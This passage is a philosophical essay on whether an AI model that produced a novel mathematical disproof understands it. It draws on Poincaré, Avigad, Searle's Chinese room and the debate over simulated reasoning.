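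Gupta and Pruthi quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought most people who check every step of a proof don't feel they have understood it until they also see why the steps come in that order. They add some abilities listed by Jeremy Avigad, such as picking out the key step, saying why a construction was natural to try, and outlining the whole argument. One could ask a model to do all this for its own proof, but as with the sum of 36 and 59, a good explanation may not describe what the model did. It would be stronger evidence of understanding if the model could adapt its method to a related problem, such as one with points in space, and predict where the method would fail.

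*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that imitating the steps of human reasoning is a way of reasoning, because it can produce new information. This view is strongest in mathematics, since a perfect imitation of a valid proof is a valid proof. The claim that understanding requires contact with the world is also less compelling for mathematics than for hamburgers. People first learn about points and distances from drawings, but no mathematician has seen the enormous arrangements that the disproof is about.

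None of this affects the view that understanding requires experience. Searle assumed that his room's answers were perfect. Given enough centuries, he could follow the model's program by hand and write out the disproof without learning that it was about points. If he was right about what understanding requires, and the model has no experience, then the disproof was correct and new, but nobody understood it until a mathematician read it.
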